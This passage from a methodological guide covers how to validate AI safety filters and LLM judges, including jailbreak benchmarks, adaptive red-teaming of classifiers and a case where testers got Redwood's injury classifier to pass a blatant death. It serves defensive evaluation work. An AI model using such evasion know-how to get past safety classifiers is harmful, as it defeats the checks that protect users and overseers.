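Some of this gap may come from pooling scores across datasets. When testers leave out one dataset at a time, a differently trained classifier scores each one, and the scores may not be on the same scale. But accuracy on individual datasets fell too. On one dataset that was half malicious, the Llama-based classifier was 94.5% accurate when part of the dataset was in its training data and 69.1% accurate when none of it was. On another, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

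The datasets were also easy to tell apart. Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the activations and 96.6% using features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses activations as a much larger set of mostly inactive features. Always choosing the largest dataset would be right only 14% of the time.

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a prompt's dataset often determines its label. Based on the published counts, a rule that scored each prompt solely by the share of malicious prompts in its dataset would have an AUROC of 0.97. None of the four classifiers reached that AUROC on held-out datasets.

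This doesn't prove that the classifiers relied on the source, and Fomin doesn't claim it does. Disabling 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets lowered the AUROC by only 0.1 points, perhaps because other features carried the same information. Seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight in training, also failed to close the gap.

Even the lower scores may be slightly too high. About 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless, had exact copies in other datasets. A prompt that is in two datasets stays in the training data when only one is left out, so leave-one-dataset-out testing does not eliminate leakage from such copies, although Fomin writes that it does. For three of the four models, Fomin also chose which layer's activations to use based on accuracy on the left-out datasets, so those datasets had some influence on the classifiers.

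The averages also hide large differences. The classifier caught 98.9% of the attacks on AI agents in one dataset when it used Llama's activations, but none when it used the smaller Qwen model's. A developer should therefore look at the result for each left-out dataset, especially those most like the traffic the filter will handle.

When cases have no source labels, testers can group them by similarity and hold out whole groups. *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (2023) grouped hate-speech cases by a language model's internal features, and scores fell on the held-out groups. Customers who buy a finished filter can't retrain it with one dataset left out, but they can test it on cases they collected themselves or that appeared after its release. Real traffic is best if they can get it. *HateDay* (2024) found that academic datasets and test suites greatly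 overstated how well hate-speech detectors performed on randomly chosen tweets.

### Holding out harm types and time periods

Leaving out one dataset is a weak test if a similar one stays in the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench are both collections of plain harmful requests. The Llama-based classifier caught 71.1% of their prompts when Fomin left the datasets out one at a time, but 44.6% when both were left out. For jailbreaks, the same change lowered accuracy only from 70.8% to 69.8%.

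Test suites can also hide this weakness. *Checking HateCheck* (2022) notes that a model fine-tuned on part of a suite may learn the kinds of hate the suite covers and still fail on others, such as hate aimed at a group it leaves out. The study therefore held out whole kinds of case.

Whether to hold out a harm type depends on the claim being tested. A filter's score on a harm it has never seen is useful for a claim about harms nobody has listed yet. If the filter's policy lists eight harms and its training data covers all of them, most of its users don't need that score.

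Nearly every deployed filter must handle prompts written after its training ended, so a split by date is usually worth making. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of their data and tested it on the next nine. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Old templates kept circulating in the later months, so the miss rate on new templates alone was probably higher. The dates are partly simulated, because Piet and colleagues estimated each template's popularity from votes on a website. The data are also from 2023, which is old for this field. The drift was slow enough to correct by retraining the detector every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels. This cut its miss rate from about 4% to 0.3% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

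### The filters that failed on new prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten publicly available safety filters on prompts from published datasets and on 145 new prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the published prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy on the new ones was only 33.8%. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. Young suggests that some filters may have been trained on the published prompts, and recommends judging filters mainly by how well they generalize.

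The table gives five of the filters. I have added two rules that don't read the prompt.

| Evaluator | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Change in points | Harmless prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | −57.2 | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | −45.6 | 91.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | −37.9 | 88.0% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | −9.9 | 64.1% |
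| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | −6.5 | 65.7% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Refuses everything | 61.5% | 93.1% | +31.6 | 0% |

A small drop in score on the new prompts counts in a filter's favor only if the filter was good to begin with. A coin toss would show no drop on average, and a filter that refused everything would do even better, because 135 of the 145 new prompts should be refused. The two filters with the smallest drops also passed the fewest harmless prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught about half of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its score had little room to fall.

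The study's listed sources add up to 1,545 prompts, but its stated total is 1,445. Both totals include the same number of prompts that should be refused, so the missing 100 are harmless prompts, perhaps the ones from JailbreakBench. The published accuracies fit the smaller total, with 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in the public set. The last row of the table assumes this mix.

Qwen3Guard's published rates imply that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones, so the different mixes don't explain its fall. Chance isn't a plausible explanation for a drop that large either, even with only 145 new prompts.

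But the new prompts may be harder as well as less familiar. The public prompts mostly ask for something harmful outright, while many of the new ones present the request as research or company business. Young wrote the new prompts to test particular kinds of attack, and acknowledges a possible bias toward styles expected to succeed.

Some of the labels are also debatable. One prompt marked for refusal asks how an organization would detect and limit a disinformation campaign. Another asks a shop to accept a late return because of a death in the family. Judging by the error rates, nearly all of the ten "boundary cases", which include a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed, were marked for refusal too. Many safety policies would allow all three prompts, so a filter that passes them may be following its own policy correctly. The annotators' high agreement (a kappa of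 0.89) doesn't show that such a filter is wrong, because they were not labelling under each filter's policy.

A mismatch like this can easily look like memorization. *GuardNet* (2026) treats ProtectAI's F1 scores, 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on JailbreakBench, as evidence that the filter had memorized its training data. But ProtectAI built the filter to detect prompt injections, and JailbreakBench's harmful prompts are plain requests. Fomin found that the same filter caught 74% of jailbreaks and none of the plain harmful requests, so it would probably have scored close to zero on JailbreakBench even if it had memorized nothing.

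Young accepts that the study can't prove contamination, and that the gap could come from a difference in the prompts. I think the results are good evidence that these filters miss many requests written in a professional style, but only weak evidence about why they miss them.

### Telling familiarity from difficulty

To find out whether familiarity raised a score, testers need new cases that are as hard as the old ones. For each public prompt, they can write a new one that breaks the same rule, uses the same kind of framing and is about the same length. Annotators then label both without knowing which is new.

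The partners may still turn out harder, so a comparison filter is useful. It should be one that can't have seen the public prompts, perhaps because its training ended before they appeared. If *S* is the share of cases a filter judges correctly, the estimated effect of familiarity is

(*S*_old − *S*_new) for the suspect filter − (*S*_old − *S*_new) for the comparison filter.

Suppose the suspect filter scores 91% on the old prompts and 75% on the new ones, while the comparison filter scores 70% and 64%. The new prompts seem to be about six points harder, so familiarity with the old prompts would explain the other ten points of the suspect filter's 16-point drop. This estimate is rough because the harder prompts may not lower the score of a filter that starts at 91% by the same six points.

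Spiesberger and colleagues used a cleaner design, which requires training the model. They split a benchmark at random, so that the halves were equally hard on average, and fine-tuned a model on exact or reworded copies of one half. On MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both the half the model had trained on and the half it hadn't. Accuracy didn't change on a related benchmark, but the model scored close to chance there, so a small gain could have gone unnoticed. Training on texts that covered similar subjects but weren't copies barely helped.

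A tester who compared only the two halves would have found no difference and concluded that the training had not inflated the score. The model seems to have learned something about MuSR questions in general. Testers could also miss this kind of learning if they use partner prompts in the same style as the originals. If a filter does equally well on old prompts and their partners, testers can rule out memorization of individual prompts, but they still need cases from another source to rule out familiarity with the style.

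### How repeated use wears out a test

A well-separated test set still loses its value if developers keep using it to choose between versions. Suppose they try 20 versions of a judge's prompt on 100 held-out cases, and every version is truly 80% accurate. If the versions' errors are independent, each score has a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04,

or four points, and the best of the 20 will score about 87% on average. On fresh cases the winner would go back to about 80%. With 1,000 cases, the best would score about 82%. Real versions share many of their errors, which makes the inflation smaller.

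A filter can also gain a false lead if it is tuned more than its rival. *Baszta* compared its filter with a rival, Sójka, on 520 prompts. Its developers had picked the version of their filter that scored best on these prompts and had set its thresholds using some of them, while Sójka kept its default threshold. Baszta led by 0.699 to 0.619 on macro F1, the average F1 score across five categories of harm. When the developers tuned both filters on the same 187 prompts and tested them on the other 333, Sójka led by 0.782 to 0.712. Neither lead was reliable, because one category had so few cases.

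*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed that reusing held-out cases can make a classifier appear to work when it is no better than chance. The experiment used 20,000 cases, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Half of the cases were for training and half were held out. A simulated analyst kept the features that were correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out half because the analyst had used those same cases to check all 10,000 features, and the small amount of information revealed by each check added up.

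The simplest remedy is to make every choice using a separate development set, then run the finished evaluator once on the held-out set. If the developers change the evaluator because of the result, they need new held-out cases to test it again.

When one run is too few, someone outside the team can hold the cases and answer only yes or no to questions such as "Is this version above 90%?" Dwork and colleagues show why this helps. Ten yes-or-no answers can come out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, so they can lead a developer with a fixed procedure to at most 1,024 different final evaluators. With 2,000 cases, a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance that any one evaluator's score is five points too high at no more than

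e^(−2 × 2,000 × 0.05²) = e^(−10), or about 0.0045%.

Multiplying by 1,024 gives 4.6%, so even after ten answers, the chance that the final score is inflated by five points or more is less than 5%. With 1,000 cases, the same calculation gives no useful limit on that chance.

Dwork and colleagues also propose a reusable holdout, in which a program called Thresholdout sits between the developer and the held-out cases. The developer submits a version, and the program compares that version's scores on the training and held-out cases. If the scores are close, the program returns only the training score, so the developer learns almost nothing about the held-out cases. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. In the experiment with random data, this prevented the false 63%.

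The formal guarantee needs more held-out cases than most evaluator tests have. The paper's main theorem requires more than five million to answer 100 questions to within five points, with 95% confidence and a budget of one. The experiment used 10,000 cases and looser settings that the theorem doesn't cover. For a few hundred or a few thousand hand-labelled cases, a single final run or a handful of yes-or-no answers is more practical. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) suggests using methods like Thresholdout to explore ideas and a separate set to confirm them before publication.

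### Renewing the cases, and the cost of keeping them secret

Testers can also replace the cases regularly. Young mentions LiveBench, a language-model benchmark that takes its questions from recent sources and changes them every month. A new batch may be harder or easier than the last, so testers should run at least one unchanged evaluator on both. If that evaluator's score falls by four points, a similar fall in the other evaluators' scores is probably due to the cases.

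Private cases stay useful longer, but outsiders can't check them. Other researchers found the wrong labels in RVL-CDIP and the weak tests in SWE-bench Verified because they could read the cases. Young reasonably withheld the detailed prompt templates to prevent misuse, but as a result readers can't count how many of the 135 refusal labels are debatable.

Secrecy also makes results hard to compare. Bielik Guard, another Polish filter, was tested by its developers on 3,000 private prompts from real traffic. *Baszta* reports that it had 77.7% precision there, compared with 31.6% for a competitor called HerBERT-PL-Guard. Bielik Guard's developers did not publish sensitivity, so nobody else can tell how many harmful prompts each filter missed. Baszta's developers had to run the competitor on public data, where it did better than their own filter on three of four benchmarks. They could search only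 their own training data for copies of the public prompts, so they had to presume that the other companies' filters had not been trained on them.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the current cases private and publish the labelling rules, the number of cases of each kind and a random sample. Testers can release the full set when they retire it, and an independent auditor can check the labels before then. If testers publish a cryptographic hash of the file at the start, anyone can later confirm that they didn't change the cases after seeing the results. Sending private cases to a commercial filter shows them to the company that runs it, so those cases may not be private the next time.

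### Test cases written by a related model

A new, private test with no cases copied from the training data can still resemble that data if the same language model wrote both. A filter can then learn how that model writes harmful requests and do well on the test without recognizing harmful requests written by people. A judge may have a similar advantage on cases written by its own model family.

The closest evidence, from *Preference Leakage* (2025), concerns judges of responses. Li, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other. The paper measures bias as how far a student's win rate under the judge that wrote its training data exceeded the average of its win rates under the two judges.

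With students based on Mistral 7B, the excess averaged 23.6% for GPT-4o with Gemini, 16.4% for Llama with Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o with Llama. A second student model gave the same pattern. Both biased pairings include Gemini, so some of the effect may be specific to that model. The study didn't test cases written by an evaluator's own family, which may produce a larger or smaller bias.

*Baszta* gives some evidence about how the style of training data affects test scores. Its developers trained a filter partly on synthetic prompts written to resemble those in their main test. None of the test's 520 prompts matched the training data exactly, but removing all the synthetic data lowered one version's macro F1 from 0.633 to 0.472. The size of the effect is uncertain because the test is small and the thresholds were fitted to it. A test that the training data was written to resemble also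 can't show how the filter would handle prompts in other styles, though the added data may have improved the filter, as the developers believe.

Ideally, people write at least some of the test cases. When that is too expensive, testers can use models from several companies, exclude any that wrote or labelled the evaluator's training data, and report a separate score for each model's cases. If the evaluator does much better on one model's cases, testers should check whether unrelated evaluators do too, since that model may just write easier cases. Companies often don't disclose which models helped produce their training data, so testers may have to ask. If they get no answer, the only safeguard is to include some cases written by people.

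## Adversarial cases and what a score on them means

Held-out cases can be new to an evaluator and still be easy for it. To find its weaknesses, testers need adversarial cases, which evaluators tend to get wrong. Testers can write cases meant to cause errors, select cases that existing evaluators got wrong, or attack a particular evaluator, adjusting each attempt based on its previous verdicts.

Choosing cases for their difficulty changes what the score means. Suppose one filter makes 10 errors on 1,000 cases and another makes 200. If testers collect each filter's errors into its own hard set, both filters score zero on their sets, although the second is wrong 20 times as often. The errors are worth studying, but the zero scores result from how the testers chose the cases.

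### People who try to cause errors

The usual way to collect adversarial cases is to show writers a model's answer to each case as they write it, and often to pay them a bonus when the model is wrong. Other people then check the label, because a case should count only if a careful person would get it right. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) used this method for language inference and found that writers without special expertise were very good at finding models' weaknesses.

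*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the method into a public platform. One of its first four tasks was hate-speech detection. Trained analysts wrote content over four rounds, and the developers retrained the detector after each round. Of the 41,255 cases, 43.9% fooled the detector they targeted. The final detector scored 94% on HateCheck, a test set that was not written for that detector.

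The 43.9% is the share of attempts that worked. It depends on the writers' skill and patience as well as on the detector, so it doesn't estimate how often the detector would be wrong about ordinary posts.

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that separates the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of keeping only the questions that fool it. The researchers randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions about Wikipedia passages, either in the ordinary way or with a bonus for each question a language model got wrong. The table gives the share of questions that two models, BERT and RoBERTa, answered exactly right. The three new question sets cover the same passages.

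| Questions | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Original test questions | 73.3% | 73.5% |
| New questions, written in the ordinary way | 32.5% | 32.7% |
| New questions, written to fool BERT | 29.6% | 28.6% |
| Only those that did fool BERT | 0% | 7.3% |

The largest drop came before anyone tried to fool a model. The new writers had different habits, and the passages were ones where at least one question had fooled BERT, which probably lowered all three new scores. When writers tried to fool BERT, its score fell only three more points, and discarding their failed attempts lowered it from 29.6% to zero. The two models were equally good on the original questions, but a reader who saw only the last row would think both were nearly useless and RoBERTa was clearly better.

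Testers should keep every valid attempt to fool the evaluator, including those it judged correctly. The score on all attempts estimates how well the evaluator does against writers like the ones who made them. Testers should use the attempts that fooled the evaluator mainly as a list of problems to investigate.

### Selecting the cases that existing evaluators get wrong

It takes less work to start with a large collection of cases and keep the ones that an existing evaluator fails. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied the effects of this kind of filtering in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using 18 language models and an algorithm called AFLite. AFLite trains many weak classifiers on one model's internal representation of the cases, removes the cases that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats until few such cases remain.

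Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on MultiNLI before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would get about 33%. The ranking of the models also depended on which model did the filtering. Almost every model fell several places when Phang and colleagues used it as the filter.

Rankings become unreliable when test cases are chosen because one filter got them wrong. Suppose filters A and B each make 100 errors on 1,000 cases, and testers keep the 100 cases that A got wrong. A scores zero on these cases. If the filters' errors are independent, B fails about 10 of them and scores about 90%. If B shares 60 of A's errors, it scores 40%. Either way, the filters are equally accurate on the full collection, so B's score on the selected set measures only how many of A's errors it avoids.

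Selection also raises the proportion of bad labels. Phang and colleagues found that filtering with stronger models kept more of the cases that human annotators had disagreed about. As with filtering by word counts, some of the remaining cases may be mislabelled, so people should recheck the labels before using these cases to criticize an evaluator.

### The dispute over adversarial collection

Researchers disagreed in 2021 about whether benchmarks should consist of such cases. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argued that collecting the failures of current models is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. One of their objections was that this method rewards models for being different instead of better. A developer could top the leaderboard by training a model on different data, so that its mistakes differ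 from those of the model used to collect the cases and fall outside the benchmark.

They also objected that this kind of selection drops the cases the original model already handled. If a hate-speech detector catches every direct threat, a test made of its misses will contain no direct threats. A later detector that misses every direct threat would lose no points.

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) went further and argued that absolute scores on adversarially collected sets are meaningless as measures of ability. People reasonably disagree about some labels, so even a careful annotator will sometimes be in the minority. Someone could collect those cases into a test on which that annotator would score 0%.

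Kiela and colleagues had answers to several of these objections. They argued that the worst case matters more than the average when a system has a critical job, and they recommended using several models to collect cases, so that the set does not depend on one model's quirks. They also advised keeping the cases from earlier rounds and testing on ordinary data as well. In recommending ordinary data, they conceded much of Bowman and Dahl's point, since that data would then supply the estimate of average performance.

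Later experiments partly supported both sides. Phang, Bowman and colleagues confirmed that rankings depend on the model used to select the test examples, but added that some instability is natural when every model scores close to chance. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues found that training on adversarial questions usually made models better on other adversarial questions but worse on a varied group of 12 datasets.

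That study collected its data in a single round. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds and updated the model after each one. For the first four rounds, training on ordinary data produced the more accurate model. By the end, the model trained on adversarial data made 26% fewer errors on a test that experts wrote without trying to fool a model. The adversarial cases were also more varied than the ordinary ones, which eases the worry that writers will fixate on a few oddities. These results are a good reason to train on adversarial cases, but they do not make a score on those cases a better measure of ability.

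The dispute is easier to settle for safety filters than it was for general benchmarks. Some users will deliberately look for a filter's errors, so developers need to know which errors are easy to find. They also need to know how often the filter is wrong in ordinary use, which they can measure only on cases that weren't chosen for their difficulty.

### A coin flip for safety

Selection can also enter a test without anyone intending to make it harder. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) tested four judges (Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's judge, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3) on the responses of chatbots under attack. The researchers put 100 harmful requests, or "behaviours", from HarmBench to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using five methods that ranged from repeated plain requests to automated searches.

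People rated each response from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. They rated the model's willingness to comply, so instructions that would not work could still count as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired people to label another 4,272, for a total of 6,642, although the paper gives the total as 6,442 in one place.

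The paper also lists 1,437 harmful responses (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%). The percentages are almost certainly swapped, because 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total. The counts also fit the paper's report that the number of responses falls as the rating rises from 1 to 5. The two harmless ratings must therefore cover at least 40% of responses, more than the printed 22%.

The researchers compared the judges on a subset of 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of model and attack. Accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. On responses to plain requests, HarmBench's judge was right 45% of the time for one model and 58% for another. Changing the threshold would not have helped much. JailJudge's AUROC on one model's responses ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

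The judges often agreed with each other even when they were wrong. On the paper's scale, agreement ranges from 0, when the judges split evenly, to 1, when they are unanimous. For several of the 100 behaviours, average agreement was close to 1 but the judges consistently contradicted the human labels. Averaging the judges' scores did not solve the problem.

These errors can make attacks look more successful than they are. Researchers usually count an attack as successful if a judge flags any of the responses it produces, so an attack that makes thousands of attempts has thousands of chances to trigger a false alarm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for this by multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. In one comparison, Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, dropped from the highest success rate to the lowest after the correction.

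This correction removes false alarms but doesn't add the harmful responses the judge missed, so it is rougher than one that uses both of the judge's error rates. It can also overcorrect when an attack produces several flagged responses to the same request. If precision is 25% and the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of five flagged responses is harmful is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. The paper therefore advises collecting several flagged responses for each behaviour. However, if the judge has made the same mistake on all five, reading the extra responses takes work and adds little.

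### What the selection step did to the result

People labelled only responses that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, because most attempts end in an obvious refusal and labelling those would have used up the budget. This choice greatly affects what the accuracy figures mean.

Suppose a chatbot produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are harmful, and two judges each have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The first judge flags 45 of the harmful outputs and 95 of the 950 harmless ones, for a total of 140. If people label only those 140, the second judge's accuracy on them depends on whether it makes the same errors as the first.

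| Outputs used for the test | Second judge's accuracy if errors are independent | If errors are fully shared |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| The 140 that the first judge flagged | 90% | 32% |
| Equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs from the 140 | 90% | 50% |

If the two judges make the same errors, the second flags the same 140 outputs and is right about only 45 of them. Balancing the set raises its score to 50%, because it flags everything in the set. StrongREJECT would also score 50% on the paper's balanced set, no matter how accurate it is on all outputs.

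Partial overlap gives a result close to the published one. Suppose the second judge flags 90% of the harmful outputs in the balanced set and repeats 76% of the first judge's false alarms. Its accuracy there is (90% + 24%)/2 = 57%, which matches the judges' average given in the paper's text. Across all 1,000 outputs, the same judge could be right 90% of the time or could be poor overall. We can't tell which from the data because nobody labelled the outputs that StrongREJECT passed.

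The study is therefore good evidence that judges share errors on hard cases, but it doesn't measure their accuracy on all outputs. Its results also can't be compared directly with those of earlier tests in which judges agreed closely with people, because those tests included easy cases.

The finding about attack success is better supported, because researchers count flagged outputs as successful attacks, and only 22% of the flagged outputs that people labelled were harmful. But even a fairly accurate judge could have precision this low. A judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity would have 22% precision if about 3% of the outputs were harmful.

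The selection step may also explain why the responses did not become more harmful as the automated attacks progressed. StrongREJECT had removed most refusals at every stage, so if an attack worked mainly by reducing refusals, its progress would not show in the remaining responses. The paper's appendix gives a similar explanation.

Testers with a limited budget can label every output that at least one of several judges flags, plus a random sample of the outputs that all of them passed. To estimate overall accuracy, they need to weight each group by its size. The estimate of sensitivity will still be imprecise if harmful outputs are rare.

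The researchers also released JudgeStressTest, a set of 971 responses that at most one of the four judges got right. The four judges' average accuracy on this set is therefore at most 25%, while random guessing would score about 50%. A new judge that scores 50% may only be guessing, even though its score is at least twice the four judges' average.

To check whether these cases were also hard for judges not used to select them, the researchers selected cases with three judges and tested the fourth. Three of the judges had published accuracies of 17% to 30% on the cases that all the others got wrong, compared with 51% to 59% overall. If the errors had been independent, each judge would have done about as well on these cases as on the rest. This is the paper's clearest evidence of shared errors, and it makes the set useful for testing whether a new judge has the same weaknesses.

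A second set, ReliableBench, keeps the 41 behaviours that the judges handled best. The judges' average accuracy rises to 70%, from either 57% (according to the paper's text) or 53% (according to a figure caption). Some of the gain may be luck, since the researchers chose the behaviours using the same results. Attack success measured on this set may be more trustworthy, but it applies only to harms that are easy to judge.

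### Judges that make the same mistakes

Other studies have measured how much evidence several judges provide when their errors overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items from each of three language-inference datasets. The correct label for each item was the majority answer of 100 people. On MultiNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. With judges in place of cases, the formula for the effective number of reworded cases gives

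9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18,

so the nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. They were unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of those, or 90.9%, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on 99.99% of unanimous items. The panel's majority vote was about as accurate as its best member (72.0% against 71.8%) and clearly worse on the other two datasets. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or using a more elaborate statistical method, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

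Some of the 51 may not be clear mistakes. Kohli deliberately included many items on which the 100 people disagreed, so a judge could be "wrong" by choosing an answer that a large minority also chose. But disagreement among people explained only a small part of the correlation on MultiNLI.

Accurate judges can share many of their errors, as the more accurate models did on Kim and colleagues' exam questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses from the benchmark RewardBench. Each judge was 91–93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. At that rate, two judges that are each wrong on 8% of pairs would both be wrong on about 5% of them, instead of 0.6%. The three judges together provided as much evidence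 as 1.4 independent judges.

On 300 pairs from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, the same three judges averaged 71% accuracy, and the correlation was 0.60. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, so voting was slightly worse than picking one judge at random.

Adding weaker judges to a panel can sometimes help because they make different mistakes from the stronger ones. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six leading ones, accuracy on the safety pairs rose from 67.3% to 71.3%, a gain of only 12 pairs. On RewardBench, the mixed panel did worse than the three strongest judges alone. Testers should choose a panel by its results on human-labelled cases.

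### Testers who adapt to the evaluator

A score on a fixed set of cases overstates how well a filter will perform against adaptive opponents, who can learn from each failed attempt. Testers can instead devise new attacks on each filter and measure how much work it takes to find an error. Bowman and Dahl objected to adversarial benchmarks but thought contests of this kind could be part of good evaluation.

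*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes how Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tried this with a classifier for detecting injuries in fiction. A language model continued a three-sentence story excerpt, and the classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. The team trained a baseline classifier and then retrained it on three kinds of adversarial case: cases people wrote by hand, GPT-3's paraphrases of those cases, and cases people made with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements.

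An ordinary random test could not distinguish the classifiers. Of 100,033 new excerpts and continuations, 2,447 contained injuries. The baseline classifier missed two of these, and the three retrained versions missed three, two and two. The exact 95% interval for the miss rate is 0.01–0.30% with two misses and 0.03–0.36% with three, so the true rates could differ greatly in either direction.

The time that contractors needed to find a miss was more informative. The table gives the averages with 95% intervals.

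| Classifier | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 13 minutes (12–14) | 20 minutes (16–24) |
| After all adversarial training | 26 minutes (24–29) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

Training doubled the average time contractors needed to beat the classifier with the tool, and slightly more than doubled it without the tool. In the main comparison, the team randomly assigned each contractor a classifier each day without telling them which it was. Separate labellers confirmed that the cases described injuries. The average rightly included time spent on failed attempts, because counting only successful ones would make a strong classifier look easy to beat.

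The final classifier caught most of the cases people had written to fool earlier versions. A test made only of those cases would have made the problem look nearly solved, even though people could still find a new case it missed in under half an hour.

This method can also need much less labelling. If misses turn up at a steady average rate, finding about 33 for each classifier gives an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the average time needed to find one. At 13 and 26 minutes per miss, that takes about 21 hours of searching, plus the time to check the cases. By contrast, a random test with 100,033 labelled cases produced too few misses to compare the classifiers.

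However, the result applies only to testers with similar skills, tools and instructions. The contractors had to lower the classifier's score as far as they could while keeping an injury in the text, so they tended to write borderline cases, such as one that only implied an earlier death. The researchers used different strategies and found more blatant failures. After the paper came out, one of them took about 40 minutes with the tool to get the final classifier to pass a continuation where a character's eyes exploded and he died instantly.

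The team later said that the tone of its first write-up had been too positive. It had hoped to build a classifier that never failed as far as anyone could tell, and doubling the search time fell well short of that. It also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognize the style of the attacks used in training, without becoming much better at recognizing injuries in general. The doubling of search time without the tool does not rule this out, since the training data included cases written by hand. Testers with different methods, whose cases never entered the training data, would provide a better check.

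Testers should also report a false-alarm rate alongside time to failure, because a filter that rejects everything has no misses to find and so has an infinite time to failure. Redwood's classifiers rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. That was acceptable for a story generator, which could try again, and readers rated the filtered stories about as highly as unfiltered ones. Chatbot users would be less patient, so testers of a chatbot filter should also time how long it takes to find a harmless request that it blocks.

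Testers who find no misses can still report a lower limit on the average time it takes to find one. If misses are found at a steady average rate, the chance of finding none in *T* hours is e^(−*T*/*m*), where *m* is that average time in hours. Setting this chance to 5% gives *m* ≈ *T*/3, so 60 hours without a miss would suggest an average of at least 20 hours for those testers. The rate may change as testers improve with practice or run out of ideas, and a single published method can cut the time for everyone else to minutes.

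## A full validation of one safety filter, worked through

Suppose a phone company has an AI assistant that answers customers' questions online. The assistant can look up accounts, and a few times it has told one customer another customer's address or bill. The company wants a safety filter that reads every response before it is sent and blocks any that reveal somebody else's personal data. The company and all its results are fictional, but the published studies that bear on its choices are real.

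### The requirement

Before anyone builds a filter, the company writes down the claim it will test. The filter judges one response at a time and receives the details of the signed-in customer's account. A response is bad if it reveals personal data about anyone who isn't on that account. Quoting the customer's own address or repeating a friend's name that the customer has just typed is acceptable, but confirming that the friend has an account is bad.

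The filter's miss rate has to be below 5% and its false-alarm rate below 0.5%. The false-alarm limit comes from the company's staffing. Every blocked response goes to a human agent. The assistant writes 100,000 responses a week, and the agents can take on about 500 unnecessary conversations in that time.

By the zero-error bound, 59 bad cases without a miss and 598 acceptable cases without a false alarm would support both claims. If the company wants to promise these limits to its Spanish-speaking customers, it needs at least another 59 and 598 cases in Spanish, and the same numbers for each other subgroup it makes a claim about. Separate tests are necessary because the filter can meet the miss-rate limit overall and still exceed it in Spanish. If a tenth of the leaks are in Spanish and the filter misses 30% of those but only 1% of the rest, its overall miss rate is 3.9%, which is within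 the limit.

Since a test of the minimum size would fail many good filters, the company plans a larger one, with 200 bad cases and 2,000 acceptable cases. The filter passes if it has at most four misses and at most four false alarms, and a pass would support the same claims as a pass at the minimum size. A filter with a miss rate of 1% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would pass the larger test about 90% of the time, compared with about 30% for the minimum-size test. The company records the pass rule before running the test.

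### Five sets of cases

| Set | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Development cases | 400 bad and 7,000 acceptable responses | Writing the filter and setting its threshold |
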